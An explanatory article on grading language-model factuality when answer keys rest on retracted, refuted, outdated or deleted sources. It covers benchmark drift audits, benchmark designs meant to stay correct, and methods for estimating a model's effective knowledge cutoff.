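# Grading factual accuracy when the ground truth has been retracted or deleted

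## What it means for a fact's source to be withdrawn

A factuality evaluation tests how often a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, answers factual questions correctly. Test writers prepare the correct answers in advance from sources such as journal articles, statistical tables and government web pages. Some of these sources are later withdrawn. A journal may retract an article, or a web host may take a page offline. Often the model learned the fact from the same source or from texts that repeated it, so its answer and the official answer lose their support at the same time.

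### Questions, answer keys and graders

The usual evaluation starts from a list of questions and an answer key, which is the set of stored answers that researchers also call gold answers. A grader, who may be a person but is often a program or another language model, compares each of the model's answers with the key. The score is the share that match. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, give the comparison in symbols. If *y*ᵢ is the key's answer to question *i* and *ŷ*ᵢ is the model's answer, then over *n* questions

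score = (1/*n*) × Σ 1[*ŷ*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they do not. A model that matches the key on 83 questions out of 100 scores 0.83. Published question sets of this kind go by the name of benchmarks, and many research groups run the same benchmark for years.

The formula compares an answer with a key, so it measures truth only to the extent that the key is correct. When the key is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer loses the point.

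Some evaluators work without a fixed answer key. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, took 61 claims from retracted articles, asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true, and had two people sort the 610 replies by how far each reply affirmed the claim. This avoids relying on an outdated key, but the evaluator must still decide what counts as a good reply, which is not obvious for a retracted claim.

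### Memory and search

A language model learns facts in training, when its developer adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it better predicts each next piece of text in an enormous collection. Facts that recur in the collection shape the parameters. The date on which the collection ends is the model's cutoff. The version of ChatGPT that Thelwall and colleagues tested in September 2024 had a cutoff of 1 October 2023, so a retraction notice that a journal issued in the eleven months between could not have influenced its parameters.

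A notice from before the cutoff may not have had much influence either. Training does not store an article with a status label that can be updated. A retraction notice is published separately from the article, and newspapers, textbooks and blogs may have repeated the article's claim without the notice. Thelwall and colleagues warn that a model trained on both a flawed study and its notice may repeat the study's findings without mentioning the retraction.

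A model that answers from its parameters relies on what it learned before its training cutoff. Many chatbots can also use a search engine and give the model the text of the pages it finds, so the cutoff matters much less. But the model then relies on those pages to show that a source has been withdrawn, and often they do not show it clearly. The National Information Standards Organization (NISO), an American standards body, drew up *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) because publishers and databases mark retracted work inconsistently. Some give the notice and the article the same identifier, and others delete the catalogue entry when they should update it.

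The same model can give different answers from memory and with search, so a score means little unless the evaluator states which kind of answer it measures.

### Retraction, correction, expression of concern, deletion

A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. NISO takes its definition from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals to retract articles so flawed that "their findings and conclusions cannot be relied upon", a weaker claim than saying they are false. COPE's 2025 guidelines even recommend retraction when nobody can verify who wrote the paper, which has no direct bearing on whether its claims are true. The news site Retraction Watch covered these guidelines in *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

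A correction fixes part of a paper and leaves the rest unchanged. *Corrections and Version Control*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), reserves corrections for errors of fact that the authors or editors should have recognised at the time of publication. Evolving science does not count as error, so a paper gets no notice if it was sound when published but later work has superseded it. When it corrects a paper, the journal should publish a new version and archive the old ones. If an honest mistake changes the conclusions but the underlying science appears valid, the journal can retract the paper and republish a corrected version.

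An expression of concern is a warning short of retraction. According to Retraction Watch's summary of COPE's guidance, an editor should issue one when the doubts about an article are substantial and credible but the editor does not yet know enough to choose between a correction and a retraction, or when an investigation will take months. The editor may later clear the paper, correct it or retract it. The concern can also stay in place permanently if nobody resolves it.

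Deletion means that the text itself is gone. In journal publishing, NISO calls this removal, and the publisher takes down the full text but keeps the catalogue entry. Removal is rare, and the grounds include a court order, a risk to someone's privacy, and a licence that the authors failed to obtain. Few of these grounds concern accuracy. Sources outside journals have no such procedure, and the owner of a web page can take it down without posting a notice or giving a reason.

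The categories overlap in practice. When Thelwall and colleagues looked up 219 much-discussed articles that two databases had flagged, they found 144 with retraction notices and 9 that had been withdrawn. Another 26 had been retracted and then replaced or republished, 16 carried expressions of concern, and 12 had corrections or updates. Eleven had no official notice, only criticism elsewhere, and one had been retracted and then reinstated. An evaluator who downloads a list of "retracted papers" may well get this mixture.

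A claim whose source has gone through any of this is a withdrawn claim, whether or not the claim is false.

### Four cases

In the simplest case, a fact goes out of date without anyone withdrawing its source. India, for example, has replaced China as the most populous country. The United Nations' *India to overtake China as world's most populous country in April 2023* (2023) projected that India would pass China by the end of that April, with 1,425,775,850 people. By July 2026 JIRCAS, a Japanese agricultural research centre, put India's population at about 1.48 billion and China's at 1.41 billion. A 2015 almanac that names China was right when it was published and needs no correction. An answer key does need updating, because graders go on using it as if it were current. Jiang and colleagues point out that SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, still has China as its answer, so a model that answers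 "India" loses the point.

The cheetah *Acinonyx kurteni* is a case of refutation. Per Christiansen and Ji Mazák announced the species in 2009 from a single skull found in Gansu Province, China. Deng Tao, a palaeontologist who had spent years studying fossil mammals from the same basin, examined the skull in the paper's figures and concluded that it was a fake. In *Acinonyx kurteni based on a fossil composite* (2011), he called the forgery "the sole foundation of the paper". The journal retracted the article in 2012. The claim that *A. kurteni* was the earliest known cheetah was false even before the retraction, because there was never a genuine fossil behind it. ChatGPT still affirmed the claim when Thelwall and colleagues asked in 2024.

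A retraction usually removes evidence for a claim without showing that the claim is false. In 2012, Cornell food researcher Brian Wansink reported that schoolchildren were more likely to pick and eat vegetables that had catchy names. The journal later retracted the study, as BuzzFeed News' *An Ivy League Food Scientist Has Retracted Yet Another Study* recounts, after questions about errors and inconsistencies in more than 50 of his papers. Catchy names may still work on children, but this study is no longer a reason to think so.

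Thelwall and colleagues treat a retracted claim's status as unknown unless other research has shown it to be true or false. When three journals of the JAMA group retracted six more of Wansink's papers in 2018, Cornell told the publisher that it was "unable to provide assurances" of the studies' scientific validity, according to The Scientist's *JAMA Journals Retract Six Papers by Cornell Researcher*. It did not say that the findings were wrong. A correction can also leave the correct findings unknown. Retraction Watch's *The correct values are impossible to establish* describes Wansink's correction to a 2005 paper on food names and taste, which concedes in two places that the correct findings are unknown because the original data are unavailable.

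In the last case, the source disappears. Suppose a page on a town's website gives 1911 as the year the public library opened, and the council removes the page when it redesigns the site. The deletion is not evidence for or against the date, but a grader now has nothing to check the answer against, and a model with search will not find the page. A model that read the page before it was removed may be one of the few places where the date survives, which is awkward for a test meant to check the model's accuracy.

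### Valid time and transaction time

A distinction from database design sorts these cases out. A fact's valid time is the period during which it is true in the world, and its transaction time is the period during which the database holds it as current. For example, if an insurer's customer moves house in March and reports the move in May, there are two correct answers to where the customer lived in April. The customer was living at the new address, but the insurer's files showed the old one. A database that tracks both times closes the old entry and adds a new one instead of overwriting it, so an auditor can reconstruct last year's accounts either as they looked then or as they should have looked.

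A claim in an answer key has a valid time, the period when it was true, and a transaction time, the period when the public record listed it as true. Retracting or deleting the source ends the transaction time but does not change when the claim was true. If the world changes and the claim stops being true, its valid time ends, though the public record may still list it as true for years.

| Case | Example | When the claim held (valid time) | When the record carried it (transaction time) |
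|---|---|---|---|
| The world changed | China is the most populous country | Until about April 2023 | Past that date wherever nobody has updated the entry |
| The claim was refuted | *A. kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah | Never | 2009 to 2012, under public doubt from December 2010 |
| The evidence was withdrawn | Catchy names get children to eat vegetables | Unknown | From 2012 until the retraction |
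| The source vanished | The library opened in 1911 | Unaffected by the deletion | From posting until deletion, with no notice |

Neither date is always easy to fix. The United Nations called its crossing date approximate and subject to revision, and India had postponed the census planned for 2021, so the end of China's valid time is an estimate. Transaction time is hard to fix because science keeps no single database. Deng's doubts about the cheetah appeared in a news story in *Science* on 24 December 2010, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2011). His paper followed in August 2011 and the retraction in 2012. An evaluator has to choose which of these closed the entry. The choice matters for a model whose training data ended in mid-2011, because only the news story could have been in that data.

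A grader needs more than one date per answer. "China" is out of date as the most populous country, but it was correct in 2015, so a model can fix the answer by stating the year. Adding a year would not fix the cheetah answer. The model's cutoff belongs with transaction time, because what a model can learn in training depends on what people had published by then, whether or not it was true.

### Whose error

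In October 2026, Leslie McIntosh and Achal Agrawal asked ChatGPT whether there was any trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It picked out a study by Brian Wansink as the most directly relevant and described it as peer-reviewed, but did not mention that the journal had retracted it in April 2017 (McIntosh and Agrawal, 2026, *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*). This was clearly a bad answer about which paper to trust, as the retraction notice had been public for nine years. Whether ChatGPT would also have been wrong to repeat the study's finding is less clear. According to Retraction Watch's *First retraction appears for embattled food researcher Brian Wansink*, the journal retracted the study for "major overlap" with a paper from 2000 of which Wansink was also first author. The finding had therefore been in print before, and the notice concerns the overlap, not whether the finding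 is true. A grader who checks the citation and one who checks the claim could reach opposite results on the same reply.

When a model repeats a withdrawn claim from its sources, the evaluator has to decide whether that counts as an error. If it does, the error could be the model's, that of the people who wrote the source, or the evaluator's, for using an answer key that still depends on that source.

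## Checking an existing answer key for outdated answers

Before counting a model's answer as wrong, an evaluator should check whether the answer key is still right. Jiang and colleagues did this in July 2025 for five well-known benchmarks: TriviaQA (quiz questions), Natural Questions (queries that people typed into Google), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a short passage), TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions), and SelfAware (a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions). They measured how many answers had gone out of date and how much this distorted the scores of eight language models. Their study covers the first three steps of an audit but not the fourth, repairing the keys.

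### The four steps

The evaluator first picks out the time-sensitive questions, since most answers in a typical key will never change. Jiang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, to flag questions that have a verifiable answer which events, new leaders, scientific progress or new data could change. They ran the model three times on each question and took the majority result. On 150 questions that people had also labelled, it flagged every time-sensitive one, but about one in six of the questions it flagged was not time-sensitive.

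This filter is better at catching answers that change over time than answers whose evidence has been withdrawn. In 2010, a question about which province yielded the skull of *Acinonyx kurteni* would have seemed to have a permanent answer. To catch retractions, an evaluator also needs a list of the sources behind the key and has to check each one for a retraction notice or a dead link. Jiang and colleagues did not include such a check.

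For the lookup, the researchers tried Wikipedia first, but it supplied the source for only 22.3% of the questions. For the rest, Qwen2.5-14B split each question into two to four smaller ones, searched Google, collected facts and checked whether they were sufficient. If they were not, it rewrote the query and tried again, up to 15 times. All the searches took place on 18 and 19 July 2025, so the results have a clear date. Cost is not much of an obstacle. Jiang and colleagues told their peer reviewers that the lookup cost $49.53 for 798 questions from Natural Questions, nearly all of it in search fees.

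The evaluator then compares today's answer with the key. Exact text matching is too strict, because it would treat "USA" and "United States" as different answers. Jiang and colleagues instead asked a language model whether the two answers stated the same fact, and human checkers found its verdicts correct 97% of the time.

Last, the evaluator fixes or removes each outdated item. The evaluator can replace the old answer, for example "China" with "India", or add a date to the question, so that "Which country had the most people in 2015?" keeps "China" as its permanent answer. The choice depends on whether the question should test up-to-date knowledge or recent history. If nobody can establish the right answer, as with a finding whose original data are lost, it is sensible to take the item out of the score.

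### Three measures, worked on ten questions

Jiang and colleagues define three measures over the *n* time-sensitive questions in a benchmark. As before, *y*ᵢ is the key's answer to question *i* and *ŷ*ᵢ is the model's. The answer the search found is *t*ᵢ.

The Dataset Drift Score (DDS) is the share of these questions on which the key disagrees with today's answer:

DDS = (1/*n*) × Σ 1[*y*ᵢ ≠ *t*ᵢ]

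The Evaluation Misleading Rate (EMR) is the share on which the model gives today's answer but loses the point because the key is old:

EMR = (1/*n*) × Σ 1[*ŷ*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ and *ŷ*ᵢ ≠ *y*ᵢ]

The Temporal Alignment Gap (TAG) is the model's accuracy against today's answers minus its accuracy against the key:

TAG = (1/*n*) × Σ 1[*ŷ*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ] − (1/*n*) × Σ 1[*ŷ*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ]

Suppose a key has ten time-sensitive questions, four of them with outdated answers, and a model answers all ten.

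| Questions | Key's answer | Model's answer | Mark by the key | Mark by today's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Still right | Correct | Right | Right |
| 2 | Still right | Incorrect | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2 | Outdated | Today's answer | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | Outdated | The old answer | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | Outdated | Some other answer | Wrong | Wrong |

The drift score is 4/10, or 40%. Two correct answers lose their points, so the misleading rate is 20%. The model gets six right by today's answers and five by the key, a gap of 10 percentage points.

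Questions on which the key is still right don't affect the gap. The gap equals the share of points the model lost unfairly minus the share it won unfairly, here 20% minus 10%. It can therefore be zero even when many answers are graded incorrectly, if the model gives new and old answers equally often on questions where the key is outdated.

### What Jiang and colleagues found

| Benchmark (year) | Questions | Time-sensitive | Outdated, among time-sensitive | Outdated, among all |
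|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 11,313 | 2.22% | 37.05% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 3,270 | 13.76% | 63.78% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 7,830 | 10.19% | 24.19% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 817 | 19.58% | 36.88% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 2,475 | 11.15% | 28.26% | 3.2% |

By these figures, between a quarter and two-thirds of the time-sensitive answers were out of date. The misleading rate ranged from 7.56%, for Llama-3.1-8B on BoolQ, to 24.06%, for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions. GPT-4o-mini also gave the most up-to-date answers on all five benchmarks, so it tended to lose the most points to outdated keys. The gap was positive in 28 of the 40 pairings of model and benchmark, which means that in those pairings the model's answers matched current facts more often than they matched the key.

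The researchers also used BoolQ to test the effect of an outdated passage, asking the models each question with and without its passage. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B had a gap of 2.67 points, slightly in favour of today's answers. With it, the gap fell to −12.22, in favour of the outdated ones. GPT-4o-mini's gap fell from 4.44 to −14.89, and only the oldest model, Llama-2-7B, showed almost no change.

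BoolQ is a reading test whose answers come from its passages, so this is not quite a failure by the models. Updating only the key would make matters worse, because the old passage would then contradict the new answer. An auditor has to update the passage too, or date the question to match the old passage.

Newer and larger models also follow old text. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals of official guidance or rules in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly before it saw an outdated document. GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly, then got 74 of them wrong when shown one outdated document with each. In a separate test on 50 reversals, the dates of the document and the question made little difference, but Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer every time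 when the prompt stated when the old evidence had stopped applying. An expiry date is therefore more useful than a publication date in a benchmark that supplies passages.

### How far to trust the figures

The headline percentages cover only the time-sensitive questions. A peer reviewer of the paper calculated the figures in the last column of the table above and objected that outdated answers affected about 3% of questions or fewer in three of the five benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues replied that the distortion should be measured on time-sensitive questions because outdated keys can distort scores only there. That is reasonable for a test of current knowledge, but someone comparing overall scores needs the reviewer's figures. On Natural Questions, marking GPT-4o-mini by today's answers would raise its score by 13 points on the time-sensitive questions but by only about 1.3 points on the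 whole benchmark.

The lookup was also imperfect. Human checkers reviewed 105 of the retrieved answers and judged 89.52% of them right, which leaves 10.48% wrong. In the worst case for the study, each wrong lookup contradicted a key that was in fact correct, and so counted as drift. Then 10.48 points of the 24.19% for Natural Questions are error, and the remaining 13.71 points come from the 89.52% of questions with a correct lookup:

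(24.19 − 10.48) / 89.52 = 15.3%

So drift on Natural Questions could be as low as about 15%. Lookup errors can also hide drift, because an answer taken from an old page will match an old key. The researchers made this more likely by telling Qwen2.5-14B to accept facts as sufficient "even if the data is not the most recent", which is poorly suited to an audit of outdated answers.

The drift score counts every disagreement as a sign that the answer is outdated, even if the answer was wrong from the start. In their reply to the reviewer, Jiang and colleagues give the example of a BoolQ question on whether people have to pay to use ITV Hub, a British streaming service. The answer in the key is "yes", but viewers can now watch free with adverts. The passage describes ITV Hub+, a paid version without adverts, so it is doubtful that "yes" was ever right.

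The most serious problem is that the two extreme scores, for BoolQ and Natural Questions, contradict the paper's other results. A model's answer can match both the key and today's answer only where the two agree. If 63.78% of BoolQ's time-sensitive answers were outdated, a model's accuracy by the key and its accuracy by today's answers could add up to at most 136.22%. GPT-4o-mini's two accuracies add up to 151.11% (73.33% and 77.78%).

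The same model's results give a better estimate. It gave today's answer on 77.78% of the questions but was marked wrong for it on 17.11%, so on the other 60.67% its answer also matched the key. Drift is therefore at most 39.33%. Its answer matched only the key on another 12.66%, so drift is at least 29.77% (17.11% + 12.66%). For Natural Questions, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 35%, well above the published 24.19%. Each of the two published figures equals Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by today's answers on that benchmark, which suggests a copying mistake. TriviaQA and TruthfulQA pass the check, and SelfAware misses it by about one point.

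If this is right, BoolQ is not an outlier, and roughly three or four in ten time-sensitive answers were outdated in most of the benchmarks. Assuming the worst case for lookup errors would lower the Natural Questions figure only from 35% to about 27%. The main finding still holds, though the range of "24% to 64%" probably does not.

Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, all from 2023 or 2024. They acknowledge that they tested no large models and no reasoning models. Unlike drift, the misleading rate and the gap depend on the models tested, so an evaluator should measure them again for current models.

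### Audits from 2026

Recent audits that look for every kind of error in a key suggest that outdated answers are only a small part of the problem. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, had Claude Opus 5.5 check 612 medical exam questions. Most were questions that the leading models disagreed on or that all twelve models in the main comparison got wrong. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, re-examined every complaint and upheld 125. Of these questions, 63 were ambiguous or flawed, 37 had a second answer that was just as defensible, 22 had a plainly wrong key, and only 3 had an outdated one. Removing all 125 raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking unchanged, except for breaking a tie between two models.

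Three is probably an undercount. The auditor was given only the question, the choices and the key, so it could detect a change in medical advice only if the change was already reflected in its training. The selection also favours questions on which models disagree with the key or with one another. If the key and the models' answers were all based on the same study, and a journal later retracted it, the answers would still match the key and the question would look sound. Nananukul and Kejriwal did include 60 questions that every model got right, and the auditor found nothing wrong with any of them, but it had no retraction notices to consult.

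Auditors should check an answer key before changing it, even when many models disagree with it. In a cybersecurity audit, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged every question on which at least half the models chose the same answer against the key. GPT-5.4 then checked the flagged questions by searching authoritative sources such as official vulnerability databases. It found the key wrong in 238 cases (23.8%) and right in 653 (65.4%), so automatically adopting the models' answer would have introduced more errors than it fixed. Most of the other cases remained uncertain.

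Some items cannot be settled either way. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, re-examined the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. Experts and models together confirmed 668 questions unchanged, and revised and re-certified 1,143. They put the remaining 689 in a separate "uncertain" set, noting the source of each doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. Such a set is a good place for a claim whose evidence a journal has withdrawn, because the evaluator doesn't have to call the claim true or false. Of the team's 19 error types, the closest to retraction covers problems that later theoretical results have made invalid, but none covers a withdrawn source.

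A year of change does not always affect how systems rank. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) tested search systems on technical questions about LangChain, a software library, using collections of documents from October 2024 and October 2025. All but one of the questions still had full support in the newer collection, often in a different project's files. The system rankings on the two dates had a correlation of up to 0.978, where 1 means an identical order. The researchers judged the documents afresh for the second date, so the result shows that a refreshed benchmark can stay stable, but it does not justify leaving an old key unchanged.

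### Benchmarks designed to stay correct

Some benchmark builders try to avoid the problem by asking only questions whose answers should never change. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* for SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions. For example, a question about who a television character's partner is had to name the season. Question writers could not just add "as of 2023", because the researchers thought this would make the questions contrived. A second person answered each question independently, and the question stayed in only if the two answers agreed and the sources came from at least two websites. When a third person answered a sample of 1,000 questions, about 3% of the items had real faults.

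The rule covers answers that change as the world changes, but not answers whose supporting evidence is later lost. Two people can agree on an answer because two websites repeat the same flawed study, and if that study is retracted years later, the question will still look timeless. Wei and colleagues describe no check for retracted sources. Most of the questions are about things like awards and dates, not research findings, so few may be at risk, but finding out how many would require going through the links.

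The second remedy is to correct the labels afterwards. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. The team made most of the cuts to remove duplicates, rebalance the topics or respect publishers' limits on AI crawlers. To check the answers, it compared the original sources with those that search-equipped models found, corrected answers where it could and dropped questions on which the sources conflicted. It also added an acceptable range for numerical answers.

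Comparing sources can catch a refuted claim if some of the sources mention the refutation. But Haas and colleagues treated dead links as cleanup, removing or replacing them where possible. A dead link may be the only sign that a publisher has withdrawn a claim, so an auditor should find out why the page disappeared before deleting the link. The team describes no search for retraction notices and no schedule for rechecking the answers.

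The third remedy is to keep refreshing the key. In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) built FreshQA from 600 questions in four groups. The groups are questions whose answers almost never change, those whose answers change over several years, those whose answers change within a year, and those with a false premise. Each question has a date for its next review, and the researchers left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week. A question can move between groups. For example, "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023 but would become an ordinary question if he remarried.

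This design could handle retractions well. Once a journal withdraws the only evidence for a species, a question about that species could move to the false-premise group, where a model earns the point by explaining what is wrong with the question. But the review dates depend on how quickly answers usually change, which doesn't predict when a journal will retract a paper. People also have to maintain the key. In October 2024 the FreshLLMs project was updating the key weekly or on request, and asked users to report answers it had missed. A copy of its page on ecosyste.ms lists a version from 6 May 2025.

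*RealTime QA* (2022) replaced old questions instead of correcting them. Every Saturday its organisers published about 30 new multiple-choice questions from news quizzes, and models had a week to answer. A later model could fairly enter a past week's contest if it used only information from before that week's deadline. New questions have little time to go out of date, but a retraction often comes years after the news story, and weekly replacement gives nobody a reason to correct the old quiz.

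Newer versions of the idea automate the work. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) uses a program that fetches the correct answer when the model responds, so the key cannot lag behind its source. But the program can't fetch an answer if the page has disappeared, and the key will include any retracted finding that the page repeats.

### Version numbers and retired questions

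Scores from before and after a correction to the key are not comparable. Ahmed and colleagues handle this by testing all their models on a fixed, numbered snapshot of the key. When guidance changes again, they plan to record the new source and its effective date in a later version, keep the old version, and log the changes. An evaluator can then rerun an old model on the new key, or a new model on the old one, to see how much of a change in score comes from the key.

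The old answer is worth keeping next to the new one. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark about Vietnam's 2025 reform of its administrative units, stores both, along with questions about units that the reform left unchanged. A grader can then distinguish a model that gives outdated answers from one that is generally inaccurate about Vietnamese geography. For a retracted claim, the equivalent entry would contain the original answer, the date and type of the notice, and what is now known about the claim. Retired questions are worth archiving for the same reason, with the date and grounds for their removal.

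Outsiders can help find outdated answers only if they can see the individual questions and results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that outdated items are nearly impossible to detect from a benchmark's overall score, and that shared data on each item would help researchers decide which items to keep or replace.

In their own reports, developers put more effort into correcting scores than into recording when answer keys were last checked. The change log in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report that accompanies the model, lowers one score on a web-browsing test from 83.97% to 83.73% because three solutions had come from unintended shortcuts. This correction concerns how the model reached its answers, not whether the key was right. *Thomson* (2026), a report on another developer's models, lists SimpleQA Verified with its number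 of items and scoring method, but not when anyone last checked the answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a current test of factual recall, does have a version number. A report could give the key's version, the date of its last check and the number of retired questions in one more line.

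## Finding out what the model could have known

With a correct answer key, an evaluator can tell that a model's answer is wrong today, but not whether the model could have avoided the error. For a retraction, the evaluator can compare the date of the notice with the model's stated cutoff, the date at which the developer says the training data ends, but this cutoff is often misleading. Developers define it differently, and a model's knowledge can end much earlier in one subject than in another. Even training data that extends long past a retraction may contain very little about it.

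### What developers publish

Anthropic lists June 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. It also publishes separate dates for the end of each model's training data and the end of its reliable knowledge, which can be months apart. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of Claude Haiku 4.5's training data and February 2025 as the end of its reliable knowledge. If a journal retracted a paper in May 2025, Haiku 4.5's training data may include the notice, but the model's answers can't be relied on to reflect it.

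Google DeepMind's report *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives March 2026 as the model's cutoff but warns that its knowledge in some domains may stop at January 2025. The stated cutoff therefore doesn't establish whether the model could have known about a retraction made between those dates.

A stated cutoff can also be too early. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) report in *FinCutBench* that OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a cutoff of 30 April 2026 but also discloses that it collected some of the training data as late as August. They could find no official cutoff for the four Qwen models they tested.

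An evaluator needs to know the model's effective cutoff, the date up to which its answers show that it learned the facts about a given subject. Researchers estimate this date from either the text the model predicts best or its answers to dated questions.

### Which version of a page does the model know best?

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term and the first of these methods. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, or token, so researchers can measure how well it predicts a document. The usual measure is perplexity:

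perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the document and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position *i*. If the model gave every correct token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and models tend to predict a text better when they have trained on it or on close copies.

Cheng and colleagues downloaded monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia pages, covering April 2016 to April 2023. For each month, they measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every page, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results, and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The estimates were stable with 100 pages but erratic with 50, so the method can date a model's knowledge of a whole resource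 but not of one retracted paper.

For three models trained on a collection called the Pile, the method gave March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. But RedPajama, an open model, best predicted Wikipedia pages as they stood in mid-2019, even though its training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes. The first is that the programs developers use to delete repeated text miss near-duplicates that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. One collection, RefinedWeb, excludes Wikipedia's own site but includes copies of its pages from other websites, and a model trained only on RefinedWeb still matched the Wikipedia of about January 2020 best.

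The second cause is old text inside newer web crawls. Most developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive that repeatedly downloads a large part of the web. A crawl from 2023 contains copies of Wikipedia pages dating back to 2016, because other sites copied those pages and never updated them. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training data came from versions older than 2023.

The Pile models provide a check on this explanation, because the Pile's creators deliberately included their copy of Wikipedia three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a model trained on a version without the repeats, the sharp match with March 2020 disappeared and the best match moved earlier, so the number of copies seems to matter more than the date of the newest one.

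However, a model can learn from versions newer than the one it matches best. RedPajama, for example, trained on the 2023 pages and may well have learned facts from them. After a retraction, a model may have trained on the corrected page once and the uncorrected page many times. Unless its developer has trained it to use its newest knowledge, it may answer from the older text.

The method also requires the model's probabilities, which largely limits it to open models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applied it to five more open models. The paper also tested versions of the open model OLMo 2 on 18 facts that change regularly, and the recency of the answers did not point clearly to any one year.

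### Testing with dated questions

Anyone who can put questions to a model can use the second method. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them. They checked the drafts by hand and kept 1,713 whose answers nobody could reliably have known before the event, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The model that drafted the questions also scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the key.

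Pęzik and colleagues put the scores in date order and used an algorithm called PELT to find changepoints, dates at which the average score shifts. PELT can find several in one model's scores. They then compared these dates with the developer's cutoff and with the date the model gave when prompted.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured changepoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
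| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |

All three dates agree for GPT-4o, but they span almost three years for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Its average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before the date OpenAI gives.

Claude Sonnet 4 has two changepoints. Its average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 at the first and to 0.05 at the second, after which it declined to answer 95% of the questions. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first may mark the end of an early phase of training. But their results show a changepoint in February 2023 for at least twelve models from nine developers, and nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a training phase in the same month. A change in the questions, or in the news that the web archives captured, seems more likely.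 December 2024 is therefore the better estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.

Scores can also fall because a model declines to answer. Developers sometimes train models to decline questions about events after a certain date, so the scores may understate what these models learned. Pęzik and colleagues track refusals for this reason, but a refusal does not show whether the model could have answered correctly.

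### Measurements from 2026

Three studies from 2026 use financial and economic facts, which come with exact dates. The most current is by Li and colleagues. They wrote 9,000 multiple-choice questions about the Chinese and American economies and markets, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. To each model's monthly accuracy, they fitted a curve that starts at a high level, declines steadily and then stays at a low level. The first month at the low level is their estimated knowledge cutoff for the model.

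| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026, or January 2025 in some domains | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 (reliable), July 2025 (training data) | February 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | None for the model as a whole | June 2026 |

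These dates look closer to the developers' dates than those in LLMLagBench do, but they mark the end of a decline in accuracy that can last for months. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before its measured date. The dates also vary by subject. Haiku 5.5's accuracy reached its low level in March 2026 on questions about market movements, in June on industries and supply chains, and not until August on economic policy, close to the end of the available questions. Some estimates are also imprecise. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on resampled questions, the date for Haiku 4.5 mostly fell between July 2024 and April 2025.

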